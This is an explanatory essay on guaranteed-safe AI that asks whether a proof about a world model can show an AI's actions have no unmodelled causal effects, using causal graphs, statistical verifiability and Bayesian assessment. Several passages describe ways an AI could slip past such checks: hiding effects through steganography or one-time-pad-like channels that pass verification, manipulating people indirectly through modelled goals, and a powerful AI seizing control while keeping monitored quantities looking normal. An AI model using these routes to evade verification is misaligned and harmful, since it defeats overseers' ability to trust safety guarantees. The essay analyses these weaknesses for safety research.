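# Can the Absence of Unmodelled Causal Paths from an AI's Actions Be Tested?

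## The claim that an AI's actions affect the world only through modelled variables

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a written requirement. Engineers already use it on microchips and flight controllers, and since about 2020 some researchers have proposed extending it to advanced AI systems. Every such proof is about a model, a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings. The proof holds in the real world only if the model includes every way the system could affect the things people want to protect. It is unclear whether anyone can confirm, by observation or experiment, that none is missing.

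A hypothetical AI system schedules the pumps of a town's water supply. Its engineers' model covers the reservoir level, the pressure in the mains, the chlorine concentration and the electricity bill. The system proposes a new schedule, and a verification program proves that all four quantities will behave almost exactly as they did under the old one. The operator concludes that the new schedule will make almost no difference to the town or to anyone near it. But the new schedule draws more from the eastern wells and less from the western ones, and the water table under a farm to the east begins to sink. The proof is still correct, because it covers only the four modelled quantities and groundwater is not one of them.

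David Dalrymple (davidad) proposed much the same inference on a far larger scale in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, an early draft that he has since called largely outdated. He hypothesized that people could find a set of understandable features of the modelled future such that, if all of them stay near zero, existential safety is highly probable. In a comment, a reader restated part of the plan as a toy task: find a policy that provably puts two strawberries, identical down to the cells, on a plate "and has no other high-level effect". A proof of that last condition can cover only effects that the models can represent, and the reader added that the set of models "hopefully contains something pretty close to reality".

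### World model, safety specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives a fuller account of what such a proof would need. It uses the term guaranteed safe AI for a family of approaches with three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world outside it, so that one can work out what would happen if the system produced a given output. A *safety specification* describes which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* uses both to produce a quantitative assurance that the system meets the specification, which may be a formal proof or an upper bound on the probability of a violation. At the waterworks, the world model is the set of equations for reservoir, mains, chlorine and power. The specification might require the pressure to stay above some minimum with probability 99.9 per cent, and the verifier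 is the program that checks a schedule against both. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that without a world model, one can prove which outputs follow from which inputs but nothing about outcomes.

Their Definition 3.1 sets three criteria. The specification should encode society's criteria for risk, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier has to give a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model. The world model should cover all potential future effects of the system and its environment that are relevant to the specification. If feasible, it should do this by conservative over-approximation, which means allowing for at least everything the real system can do.

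The waterworks case depends on this last criterion, whose wording can leave out the farm. Dalrymple and colleagues have the specification refer to quantities in the model. If nobody wrote a clause about groundwater, then the water table is arguably not "relevant to the safety specification", and leaving it out of the model doesn't violate the criterion. Let W, the *outcome*, be whatever in the wider world people want the safety claim to protect, whether or not the model represents it, and let M be the *modelled variables*.

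The formal version of the definition, in an appendix to the same paper, also omits this criterion. It defines a guaranteed safe system as a policy π, a world model m, a specification and a verifier, such that the verifier's value for the pair (π, m) lies in some permissible set. The formula does not compare m with the world. The verifier takes the model as an input, so leaving groundwater out of the model would not stop it from certifying the pump schedule.

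*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an essay in defence of the programme, concedes that the guarantees are about a model of the world. It replies, as do Dalrymple and colleagues, that any strategy for building safe AI rests on assumptions about the real world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Both works also propose monitoring the running system for signs that the model is wrong. The reply is fair, but explicitness helps most with assumptions that somebody thought to write down, and a causal path left out of the model does not appear in the document that auditors read.

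Dalrymple and colleagues also do not ask for a complete model, since how much detail is enough depends on the specification and the context of use. In an online discussion of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a sceptic argued that predicting the safety-relevant variables may be as hard as predicting the whole world, because "these variables can be mediated by arbitrary intermediate variables". A defender gave examples where a narrow model is enough. One can prove that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given magnitude without modelling the earth's climate, or that a program will stop within a fixed amount of memory without predicting who will use it. How well this answers the sceptic depends on W. If W is "this program stops", few causal paths lead to it. The operator's claim that the schedule barely changes anything has about the widest W possible, so the sceptic's worry applies in full.

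### Causal graphs, and the difference between observing and setting

A causal graph gives "route" an exact meaning. Dalrymple and colleagues review the basics in an appendix on how to define harm. Each node of the graph stands for a variable, and an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second. The arrows never form a loop. Some variables get their values from outside the graph, and each of the others has an equation that computes its value from the variables with arrows into it. A *directed path* is a chain of arrows that one can follow from tail to head, such as

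schedule → draw on the eastern wells → water table → farm's well.

One variable can affect another only if a directed path leads from the first to the second.

An *intervention* sets a variable to a chosen value from outside, overriding its equation. The variables downstream change according to the remaining equations, while those upstream stay as they were. P(W | do(a)) denotes the probabilities of the outcome when somebody sets the action to a, and P(W | A = a) denotes the probabilities when somebody merely observes that the action was a. The two can differ greatly. Suppose the dispatchers had so far allowed the eastern schedule only after heavy rain. The logs would then show higher water in the farm's well on days with the eastern schedule, and a reader might think the schedule was good for the farm. But the association runs along schedule ← rain → well, which is not a directed path. When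 somebody sets the schedule regardless of the weather, the arrow from rain to schedule disappears and only the schedule's true effect on the well remains.

Zou (2026) uses the same distinction in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* to argue that safety assurance needs causal models. A predictive model may learn that collisions are correlated with poor visibility, but the engineer needs to know how worsening visibility affects safety.

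A safety claim compares two interventions, the proposed action a and a baseline a0, which might be the old schedule or doing nothing. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of proposals for AI systems that change little, lists choosing the baseline as a problem, along with choosing a measure of impact and having a world model that can predict the effect. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) take as their baseline the world in which nobody ever managed to switch the AI on. They use ordinary conditional probabilities for simplicity and mention in a footnote that one might prefer causal suppositions. This simplification matters less than it might seem, because in their set-up the start signal has to cross a wire through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it, so noise decides whether the AI runs. If this noise influences nothing else of importance,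 observing that the AI is on and switching it on lead to the same probabilities, for the same reason that assigning patients by coin toss makes a clinical trial informative.

### The no-path premise, causal sufficiency and screening off

Let A be the AI system's action. The *no-path premise* is the assumption that every directed path from A to W includes at least one variable in M. An *unmodelled path* is a directed path from A to W that includes no variable in M, like the one through the water table. The premise concerns the graph of the actual world, because the engineers' diagram would satisfy it trivially if they never drew the missing arrow.

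Unmodelled paths can arise without exotic physics. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, observes that people usually think of world models as models of the physical world, although an AI's actions have unforeseen consequences for the human social world just as much. For example, Dalrymple and colleagues, discussing road tests of autonomous cars, note that human drivers may grow more aggressive around these cars as they get used to them. A model of the car, the road and drivers' present habits omits the causal path from the car's cautious driving to drivers' future habits. Rounding can also create an unmodelled path. If M records the water temperature to the nearest degree, and a shift of a third of a degree is enough to let some bacterium grow, then the exact temperature can affect the bacterium's growth without changing the recorded temperature.

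Some definitions avoid the difficulty by listing in advance what counts. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) counts an action as having side effects if at least one *designated* external component evolves differently under do(a) than under a contractually fixed null action, and the agent cannot cheaply reverse the change. An insurer needs such a list because it has to know what it is pricing. As a definition of harm to the world, however, it would assume that the list already includes everything that matters, since harm to the farm's well would count only if somebody had designated the well. The same problem affects several measures of side effects based on how reversible an agent's actions are, which states remain reachable or how much power people keep. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026)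 notes that computing any of these requires a world model that already contains the relevant stakeholders, options and consequences.

Even if an AI's actions have no unmodelled causal paths, their influence through the modelled variables could be arbitrarily large. An exchange in *All of davidad's Comments + Replies* concerns AI influence on people that would "factor through the system's pre-agreed goals being achieved in the world". Joe Collman replied that this seems to promise only that a malicious superintelligence will manipulate your mind indirectly, which is less than he wants from something called guaranteed safe. The verifier has to limit influence through the modelled variables, and the no-path premise matters because, if it were true, limiting that influence would be enough.

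It would not do so alone. *Causal sufficiency* is the assumption that the model leaves out no common cause of its variables. Because W may lie outside the model, we must also assume here that no omitted variable influences both M and W. Such a variable is a *hidden common cause*, C. At the waterworks, rainfall is one if the engineers left it out of the model, since it fills the reservoir and raises the water table under the farm.

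*Screening off* is the property that the argument finally uses. M screens off A from W if, once one knows M, the choice of action tells one nothing more about W. In symbols, for every event E and every value m that both actions can produce,

P(W in E | M = m, do(a)) = P(W in E | M = m, do(a0)).

If somebody picks between a and a0 at random, this becomes the statistical statement that A and W are *conditionally independent* given M.

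The no-path premise and causal sufficiency together imply screening off, provided that W does not affect M, which can usually be determined from the order of events. Write the outcome as W = g(M, U), where U collects every influence on W apart from M. Under the no-path premise, A does not affect W through U, so U does not respond to the action. Under causal sufficiency, U and M have no common cause, so learning M gives no information about U. Given M = m, the outcome is g(m, U), and U has the same distribution whichever action the system took.

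### From a small change in the model to a small change in the world

If screening off holds, the operator's conclusion can be proved as a theorem. The theorem requires a measure of how much an action changes a probability distribution, or *law*. The *total variation distance* between two laws is the largest difference between the probabilities of the same event under each. It is 0 when the laws are the same and 1 when they have no possible values in common. TV(M) denotes the distance between the law of M under do(a) and its law under do(a0), and TV(W) denotes the same distance for W.

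Let p(m) be the probability that M = m under do(a), and p0(m) the same under do(a0). Let k(E, m) be the probability that W falls in the event E once M = m, which by screening off does not depend on the action. Then

P(W in E | do(a)) = Σ p(m) k(E, m),

P(W in E | do(a0)) = Σ p0(m) k(E, m),

where the sums run over all values m. The difference between the two lines is

Σ [p(m) − p0(m)] k(E, m).

Every k(E, m) lies between 0 and 1. The sum is therefore largest if k equals 1 wherever p exceeds p0 and equals 0 elsewhere. In that case it adds up all the probability that the action has moved onto some values of M from others, and this total is exactly TV(M). The same reasoning with the actions exchanged covers negative differences. Hence, for every event E at once,

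TV(W) ≤ TV(M).

Suppose the only modelled variable is the pressure, which has three levels. Under the old schedule it is low on 2 per cent of days, normal on 96 per cent and high on 2 per cent. Under the new schedule these figures are 3, 95.5 and 1.5. The new schedule has moved one percentage point of probability onto "low", so TV(M) = 0.01. If screening off holds, the probability of any event in W, even the failure of a particular farm's well, has changed by at most one percentage point. This result is appealing because the engineers can use it without knowing how W depends on M or listing the things in W.

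The argument tolerates some leakage. Suppose the action can still shift W once M is fixed, but by at most d: for every m that both actions can produce, the law of W given m under do(a) lies within total variation distance d of its law given m under do(a0). Write k and k0 for the two sets of conditional probabilities. The difference now splits into two parts,

Σ [p(m) − p0(m)] k(E, m) + Σ p0(m) [k(E, m) − k0(E, m)].

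The first is at most TV(M), as before. The second is an average of numbers none of which exceeds d. So

TV(W) ≤ TV(M) + d.

The verifier's work affects only the first term, TV(M). If d is 0.05 and the engineers tighten TV(M) from 0.01 to 0.0001, the bound falls from 0.06 to 0.0501. That may be enough for an ordinary nuisance. But the bound can support a claim that the schedule adds at most one in a million to the probability of some disaster only if d is itself below one in a million, however good the proof about M is.

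Adding variables to M makes unmodelled paths rarer and so could bring d closer to zero, but it can never lower TV(M) and usually raises it. Armstrong and Levinstein describe the extreme case as the fundamental challenge of their approach: physically, everything an AI does or doesn't do rearranges particles across all possible futures. A model at that level of detail would leave few unmodelled paths, but TV(M) would be close to 1 for any action, making the bound uninformative. A useful M therefore has to be coarse, which puts the no-path premise in doubt.

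Armstrong and Levinstein suggest describing the world by millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Each combination of values forms a cell, and one penalty they consider is the largest change in the probability of any single cell. Keeping this penalty small does not guarantee the small total variation distance that the theorem requires. Suppose that with the AI off, the world is equally likely to land in any of a trillion cells, and with the AI on, in any of a different trillion. No cell's probability changes by more than one in a trillion, but the two distributions share no cells, so the total variation distance is 1. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables, so a description this detailed leaves room for such a discrepancy. The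 penalty is only one of several candidates they offer, and replacing it with total variation distance would fix the problem.

The other difficulty is the direction of the arrows. The listed quantities, such as Io's rotation, are symptoms that a sweeping change in the world would sooner or later disturb, rather than the only means by which an AI could harm people, so the graph is A → W → M. The theorem applied to that graph gives TV(M) ≤ TV(W). A large change in the symptoms therefore implies a large change in the world, but the world can also change greatly while the symptoms change little. To infer from a small change in the symptoms that an AI has not gained great power, Armstrong and Levinstein need the further assumption that no AI can gain such power without disrupting some of the listed quantities. They concede that an extremely powerful AI might take control of the world and set those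 quantities to whatever values it chooses, and they intend the penalty to stop it before it gets that far.

### Why the no-path premise is not enough

The derivation used screening off, and screening off needed causal sufficiency as well as the absence of unmodelled paths. A small example shows what happens without it. Let every variable be 0 or 1. The operation xor, "exclusive or", gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they agree. Let C be a fair coin that the engineers left out of their model, and let

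M = A xor C and W = M xor C.

| A | C | M | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The graph has arrows from A to M, from M to W, and from C to both M and W. The only directed path from A to W is A → M → W, so the no-path premise holds. Whichever action the system takes, M is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so TV(M) = 0 and a verifier can correctly prove that the action does not change the distribution of the modelled variable. But the two uses of C cancel, so W equals A in every row. The action therefore completely determines the outcome, and TV(W) = 1.

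Screening off fails here because M carries information about C only in combination with A. Someone who learns that M = 1 knows nothing new about the coin, but if they also learn that the action was 0, they know that the coin came up 1 and can work out W from M and C.

Cryptographers use this arrangement on purpose in the one-time pad, a cipher that combines each bit of a message with a random key bit. Suppose the system outputs a bit A, a transmitter enciphers it with key bit C, and the world model represents only the traffic on the line. The traffic is random noise whatever the message, but a recipient who holds the same key reads the message and acts on it. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* lists a related objection to the programme, that a highly intelligent AI might use steganography (hiding messages inside innocent-looking material) to smuggle dangerous effects into outputs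 that pass verification.

The bound can fail even when the cancellation is well short of exact. Suppose the coin comes up 1 with probability 0.6. M is then 1 with probability 0.6 under the action 0 and with probability 0.4 under the action 1, so TV(M) = 0.2, and W still equals A every time. The engineers would expect the outcome to shift by at most 20 percentage points, but it shifts by 100. Statisticians often exclude exact cancellations as unlikely coincidences, by an assumption they call faithfulness. There is less reason to think them unlikely when a planner compares millions of schedules and is penalised for every visible change in M, because it is not choosing schedules at random. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of risks and defences, warns that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically.

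Adding the coin C to the model repairs the argument. The modelled variables are then M and C, which always agree under action 0 and always differ under action 1, so the total variation distance between the two joint distributions is 1 and the bound is correct again. The repair requires knowing which variable to add. Randomising the action does not help to find that variable, because randomisation removes only common causes of the action and other variables, and C never influenced the action.

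The version of the bound with leakage also applies to the original fair-coin example. With M fixed, the choice of action still moves W from 0 to 1, so d = 1 and the inequality becomes TV(W) ≤ 0 + 1, which is true but useless. However, d cannot be determined from the law of M under each action. If the second equation is replaced by W = M and nothing else changes, M is still a fair coin under either action, but d drops to 0 and the action has no effect on the law of W. A verifier that uses only the law of M under each action would therefore return the same certificate in both cases.

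## What it means to refute, confirm or bound the claim

Engineers could tell the two coin models apart by randomising the action and recording W along with A and M, because W always equals A in one model and always equals M in the other. So when people call an assumption untestable, it matters whether they mean that it can't be tested with the data at hand or that no experiment could test it.

### Untestable with the data at hand, and untestable by any experiment

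*An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) draws this distinction for studies in which a treatment A affects an outcome W partly through an intermediate variable M, the mediator. A trial that randomises both A and M can show whether M and W have a hidden common cause, while one that randomises only A cannot. For each arm of the first trial, one compares W with its value in the cases from the second trial where A was the same and M happened to take the same value. Any difference reveals a hidden common cause. In the fair-coin example, W is 0 whenever the action is 0 and M happens to be 1, but if somebody sets M to 1, W is 1 half the time. From this difference, the engineers would learn that something like the coin exists, even though they had never observed it.

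Other claims concern the same case under two different actions. For example, if the farm's well ran dry this March under the new schedule, would it still have had water under the old one? We can compute an answer from a causal model, but we can't rerun the same March to check it. Statisticians call such quantities *cross-world*. One of them, the effect that the treatment would still have if the mediator kept its untreated value, is a natural measure of an unmodelled path. Observing it directly would require leaving a person untreated, recording the mediator, and then treating the same person as if the untreated period had never happened. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* gives an example, based on ivermectin and river blindness, in which the standard formula for this quantity is wrong and no randomised experiment on the treatment, mediator and outcome could reveal the error.

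"No experiment" here means no experiment on the variables in question. The same work considers smoking, high blood pressure and heart attacks. The effect of smoking with blood pressure held at its non-smoking level is cross-world. But if nicotine affects heart attacks only through blood pressure, and the other toxins don't affect blood pressure, this effect equals the effect of smoking nicotine-free cigarettes. Once such cigarettes are on sale, a trial can refute the formula. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) uses the term realizability for the general question of which counterfactual quantities physical operations can sample.

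According to *Bounds for causal mediation effects* (2025), causal models that avoid cross-world assumptions impose only restrictions that are in principle possible to verify. "Verify" is too strong if it means more than "test". These restrictions require certain probabilities to be exactly equal, and an experiment can show that they are unequal but not that they are exactly equal.

### Verifiable and refutable hypotheses

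Genin and Kelly (2017), in *The Topology of Statistical Verifiability*, make this asymmetry exact. They treat a hypothesis as the set of probability distributions under which it is true. A hypothesis is *verifiable* if, for every error rate α above zero, some test meets two conditions. When the hypothesis is false, the test declares it true with probability at most α, whatever the sample size. When the hypothesis is true, the probability that the test declares it true approaches 1 as the sample grows. A hypothesis is *refutable* if its negation is verifiable. Genin and Kelly compare this to watching an unknown computer program run, where one can verify that it halts but never that it will run for ever. Genin and Kelly (2018), in *Inductive vs. Deductive Statistical Inference*, propose treating inference with a preset, arbitrarily small chance of error as the statistical counterpart of deduction.

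Their theorem identifies the verifiable hypotheses as the *open sets* in the *weak topology*, assuming independent samples from a single distribution and some mild technical conditions. A topology determines which sequences of distributions converge to a given distribution. In the weak topology, a sequence converges if the probability of each event converges, leaving aside events whose boundary has positive probability in the limit. A set is open if no distribution inside it is the limit of distributions outside it. A verifiable hypothesis that is true therefore stays true under every sufficiently small change in the probabilities.

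One half of the proof starts with a hypothesis that is true under some distribution but false under a sequence of distributions converging to it. A procedure that verifies the hypothesis must, at some sample size, declare it true with high probability under the limiting distribution. At that sample size, the probability that the procedure declares it true under the other distributions approaches the same high value as they converge to the limit. So the procedure will often declare the hypothesis true under some distribution where it is false.

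Suppose an unmodelled channel fires with probability p in each trial, independently of the other trials, and someone notices every firing. One firing refutes the hypothesis that p = 0, with no risk of a false alarm. If p is above zero, the chance of at least one firing in n trials is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which approaches 1 as n grows, so the hypothesis is refutable.

The claim that the channel is absent is not verifiable, because p, the chance that a single trial reveals the channel, can be arbitrarily close to zero without being zero. Suppose engineers will declare the channel absent if 10,000 trials come back clean. If p is one in a million, they have about a 99 per cent chance of making a false declaration. Longer testing does not remove the problem, because for any number of trials n, a channel with p = 1/(100n) produces a clean record about 99 per cent of the time.

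The hypothesis "p is below 0.01" is different because, if p is 0.004, the hypothesis stays true when p changes a little. If it is false, the chance of 500 clean trials is at most 0.7 per cent. But a procedure that verifies it must also succeed when p is 0.009 and some firings occur. Genin and Kelly's proof supplies a suitable rule, which is to declare the hypothesis true when the observed frequency of firings is below 0.01 by a margin that shrinks as the sample grows. They choose the margin so that the chances of error at all sample sizes add up to at most α. An engineer can therefore check the results after every trial and stop at any point without exceeding the permitted error rate.

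Verifiability also depends on which distributions the investigator considers possible. Suppose the engineers know that any channel of the relevant kind would fire at least once in a thousand trials on average. Then p is either 0 or at least 0.001, so "p = 0" becomes verifiable. If a channel existed, the chance of 10,000 clean trials would be less than one in 20,000. But the engineers cannot verify from clean trials that there are no weaker channels, so this knowledge has to come from elsewhere, such as physics.

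Genin and Kelly also define a weaker kind of success, verification in the limit, and "p = 0" meets that standard. An engineer who says "no channel" until one fires, and "channel" from then on, will eventually settle on the truth. However, the engineer has no bound on the chance of being wrong at any particular time, which matters because an operator has to decide on a particular date whether to deploy.

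### Exact absence and bounded effect

"There is no unmodelled channel" and "the unmodelled channel has a small effect" are different claims. No developer can meet an auditor's demand for trials that establish exact absence, but a developer can establish a bound on the channel's effect. A critic who says that a channel exists can prove it if the channel fires.

The bound also suffices for the argument from M to W. In the inequality TV(W) ≤ TV(M) + d, d limits how far the action can shift W once M is fixed. Suppose that the channel fires with probability at most p for every value of M, and that W keeps its baseline distribution given M whenever the channel does not fire. Then the distribution of W given M changes by at most p in total variation, so d is at most p. Engineers who verify that p is below 0.01 can use 0.01 for d instead of zero, which they cannot prove, but only for the conditions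 in which they ran the trials. A smaller bound requires more trials.

When W can take a continuum of values, a complication arises because total variation distance covers every event, including those nobody would think of listing. Suppose that under the old action W is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose also that this interval is divided into a large, even number of equal strips, and that the new action spreads all the probability evenly over the odd-numbered ones. The probability that W falls in an odd-numbered strip then rises from one half to 1, so TV(W) is 0.5. But as the strips get narrower, the new law converges in the weak topology to the old one. Genin and Kelly's theorem therefore implies that "TV(W) is below 0.1" is not verifiable if the engineers consider laws of this kind possible. With a million strips, a thousand samples would look evenly spread.

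The difficulty disappears if W has finitely many values, such as "the well runs dry" and "the well holds", because weak convergence then implies convergence in total variation. Engineers can verify a bound on such a coarse outcome, but they need a further assumption to extend it to everything in W, for example that harm never depends on arbitrarily fine differences.

### Experiments and counterfactuals

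*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) extends the correspondence between open sets and verifiable hypotheses from passive samples to experiments. It sorts the facts about a causal model, made of a graph and equations, into three levels. Observational facts are the probabilities that a passive observer would find. Experimental facts are the probabilities under each intervention. Counterfactual facts concern several interventions on the same case, such as the probability that the well runs dry under the new schedule but would not have under the old one.

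Observation alone never determines what an experiment would show. Ibeling and Icard show that any observational distribution permitted by their framework could have come from a model in which no variable affects any other. Someone with only the waterworks' logs and no assumptions about how the dispatchers chose schedules can therefore always attribute an association between schedule and well to something that affects both, such as rain.

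Ibeling and Icard's main theorem compares the counterfactual level with the experimental one. Experiments sometimes settle every counterfactual, for instance if the model is fully deterministic. The theorem shows that the sets of experimental facts for which this happens form a *meager* set, which is negligible in a topological sense. A meager set contains no nonempty open set, so nobody can verify that the world is in such a state, even with a fresh sample from every conceivable experiment at each step. Ibeling and Icard conclude that any assumption strong enough to justify arbitrary counterfactual inferences from observational and experimental data is itself unverifiable.

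This theorem does not by itself cover the no-path premise, because the operator does not need arbitrary counterfactuals. Screening off compares the distribution of W given M under two interventions, so it belongs to the experimental level. If the variables have finitely many values, screening off is an exact equation between probabilities that experiments can estimate. Experiments can refute this equation but not verify it, for the same reason that they can refute but not verify "p = 0". Testing is even harder for continuous M, because of impossibility results on testing conditional independence.

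One of Ibeling and Icard's examples does bear on the premise. Translated to the waterworks, it compares two models of the farm's well. In the first, the well runs dry on half of all days, and the schedule never affects whether it does. In the second, the new schedule dries the well on a fraction e of days when the old one would not have, and the old schedule dries it on an equal fraction when the new one would not have. The two effects cancel, so the well runs dry half the time under either schedule, and every experiment on schedule and well gives the same results in both models. Suppose that every effect of the schedule on the well bypasses M. The no-path premise is then true in the first model and false in the second, and no experiment on these two variables can show which model is right.

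The fraction e can be anything below one half, so the schedule might determine the outcome on nearly every day. The operator's claim about probabilities still holds, because the schedule does not change how often the well runs dry. A farmer seeking compensation for a particular day when the well ran dry would have good reason to care about the difference. The operator would also have reason to care if the harmful days had something in common, such as dry weather, because a run of such days would then raise the risk.

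### How far a clean record raises the probability of absence

Genin and Kelly's definitions do not depend on how plausible a hypothesis was before the trials. A Bayesian, who assigns probabilities to hypotheses and updates them on evidence, can correctly object that 10,000 clean trials make a channel less likely. A clean record is certain if p = 0 and less than certain for any other value of p, so each clean trial raises the probability that the channel is absent, provided that the Bayesian gave absence some probability to begin with.

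This proviso excludes any prior that spreads its probability smoothly over the interval from 0 to 1, because such a prior gives the exact value zero no probability, and no evidence can change that. *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008) traces the usual remedy to the statistician Harold Jeffreys, who put a lump of probability on the exact hypothesis and spread the rest over the alternatives. If the lump on "p = 0" is one half, the updated probability that p = 0 depends on the *Bayes factor*, which is the probability of the record if p = 0 divided by its average probability over the alternatives.

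*From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) computes the Bayes factor for the law that the sun always rises. If the alternative treats every probability of sunrise as equally likely, n sunrises give a factor of n + 1, and a single failure makes it zero. For the channel, 10,000 clean trials give a factor of 10,001. With even prior odds, the posterior probability of absence is then 10,001/10,002, or about 0.9999.

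This looks close to confirmation, but it depends on the uniform prior, under which a channel, if there is one, has a 99 per cent chance of firing more than once in a hundred trials. Few people worried about a subtle unmodelled path would expect that. A *log-uniform* prior from one in a billion to 1 instead gives each factor of ten the same probability. The average probability of a clean record under the alternatives is then

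(1 / ln 10⁹) ∫ (1 − p)^10,000 / p dp,

with the integral running from 10⁻⁹ to 1. This comes to about 0.53, so the Bayes factor is only 1.9 and the posterior is 1/(1 + 0.53), or about 0.65. A hundred times as many clean trials would raise it only to 0.77.

*J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) covers a family of priors between these extremes, indexed by a number α. Under such a prior, a channel that exists fires on average once in α + 1 trials. After n clean trials, the Bayes factor for absence is n/α + 1. This omits a halving that the paper includes because it splits the law's prior probability between "always" and "never". The table gives the results of 10,000 clean trials for an assessor who starts with a probability of one half that p = 0.

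| Prior for p if a channel exists | Chance of a clean record if a channel exists | Posterior probability of absence |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |
| α = 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.92 |
| α = 10,000 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Log-uniform from 10⁻⁹ to 1 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Log-uniform from 10⁻³⁰ to 1 | 0.86 | 0.54 |

The trials are the same in every row. They nearly rule out values of p well above one in 10,000 but do little to rule out values well below it, so the posterior depends mostly on how much probability the assessor gave to very weak channels. Bounded claims are less sensitive to the prior if the bound is loose. Under both the uniform prior and the log-uniform prior from one in a billion, the probability that p exceeds one in a thousand ends up below one in a million. But the probability that p exceeds one in a million is about one in 10,000 under the uniform prior and about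 13 per cent under the log-uniform prior. For a disaster whose probability must stay below one in a million, the conclusion still depends mostly on the prior.

Engineers who assess safety-critical software face the same problem and use conservative Bayesian inference to handle it. The assessor states only the prior probabilities that the evidence supports, then computes the worst result over all priors consistent with them. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives this worst case for the probability that the next m uses will all succeed. Suppose our assessor assigns probability one half to "p = 0" and commits to nothing else. The worst prior for the claim of exact absence then puts the other half on values of p too small for the trials to have detected, so the posterior probability of absence stays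 at one half despite the clean record.

For the claim that the next 10,000 trials will also be clean, the record does help. If the other half of the prior sits on a single value of p, let q be the chance that this value gives 10,000 clean trials. The probability that the next 10,000 are clean as well is

(1 + q²) / (1 + q).

This is smallest at q = √2 − 1, where it equals about 0.83 and p is about one in 11,000. Larger values of p make the clean record too improbable, and smaller values barely lower the result. Before any trials, the worst case was 0.5. Salako and Muhammad remark that conservatism is relative because the worst prior for one claim need not be the worst for another, as the two claims here show.

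Even the figure of 0.83 depends on the initial probability of one half given to "p = 0". Without it, the assessor could not exclude a prior concentrated near p = 1, and the worst case would be zero no matter how long the clean record was. For software, Salako and Muhammad list other support for prior beliefs, including detailed analysis of the code, the quality of the development process and successful operation elsewhere. To get the same benefit for an unmodelled path, an operator needs a comparable reason to believe, before the trials, that the path doesn't exist.

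A clean record can also leave the odds unchanged. The two models of the farm's well assign the same probability to every record of experiments on the schedule and the well, so no such record changes a Bayesian's odds between them. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* grants that a Bayesian who found no sign of a hidden common cause in the larger trial would almost certainly become more confident in the cross-world assumption too. It adds that the ivermectin example shows why even a Bayesian must think carefully about the mechanism that produced the data.

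All these calculations treat the trials as independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) finds that this assumption can be very optimistic as failure-free tests accumulate. If the assessor doubts independence, further failure-free tests can eventually lower confidence that the failure probability is below the required bound. A long failure-free run could occur because failures are rare, but also because the trials tend to repeat one another's outcomes. If the waterworks ran all its trials in one wet spring, 10,000 failure-free hours might be little more informative about the farm's well than the first few hundred.

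## Why passing a conditional independence test does not confirm it

The calculations about rare channels assumed that somebody notices every time a channel fires. But a sinking water table looks the same whatever caused it, so engineers would usually have to look for an unmodelled path statistically. If they choose the action A at random and record M and W each time, screening off means that A and W are conditionally independent given M, a property for which statisticians have many tests.

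### What the test computes

A test uses n records of A, M and W to compute a *statistic*, a number that tends to be large when A and W are associated among records with similar M. It rejects conditional independence if the statistic is larger than chance would plausibly make it. The test's *level* is the highest probability it allows of rejecting conditional independence when it holds, often 5 per cent. Its *power* against a particular dependence is the probability that it rejects when that dependence exists.

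When M has only a few values, such as low, normal and high pressure, engineers can use a permutation test. They group the days by pressure and shuffle the schedules among the days in each group, without changing whether the well ran dry on each day. Under conditional independence, each shuffled record was as likely as the real one. The *p-value* is the share of shuffles whose statistic is at least as large as the real record's, and the test rejects conditional independence if this share is at most 0.05. Suppose there are six days, all with normal pressure, and the well ran dry on all three days with the new schedule and on none of the three with the old. There are 20 ways to assign the new schedule to three of the six days, and only one assigns it to all three dry days. The p-value is 1/20, or 0.05, so the test just rejects conditional independence.

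With four days, two under each schedule, even the most extreme record has a p-value of 1/6, so the test cannot reject independence, whatever happened to the well. The engineers could truthfully report that they found no significant dependence without having learned anything about the farm. Failing to reject is evidence for screening off only to the extent that the test had power to detect the dependence people fear.

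### No power without assumptions

For continuous M, a test may have no useful power. In *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, Shah and Peters (2019) proved that if a test keeps its false-alarm rate at or below 5 per cent for every conditionally independent distribution with a density, its power is at most 5 per cent against every conditionally dependent distribution with a density. A rule that ignores the data and rejects at random one time in twenty does equally well. The theorem holds at every sample size. It also covers tests whose false-alarm rate falls to 5 per cent only in large samples, if it does so *uniformly*, meaning at a rate common to all the conditionally independent distributions. Only M has to be continuous, so the theorem applies to a choice between two schedules. It does not apply to testing independence without conditioning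 on M, because shuffling the data then gives valid tests that have power.

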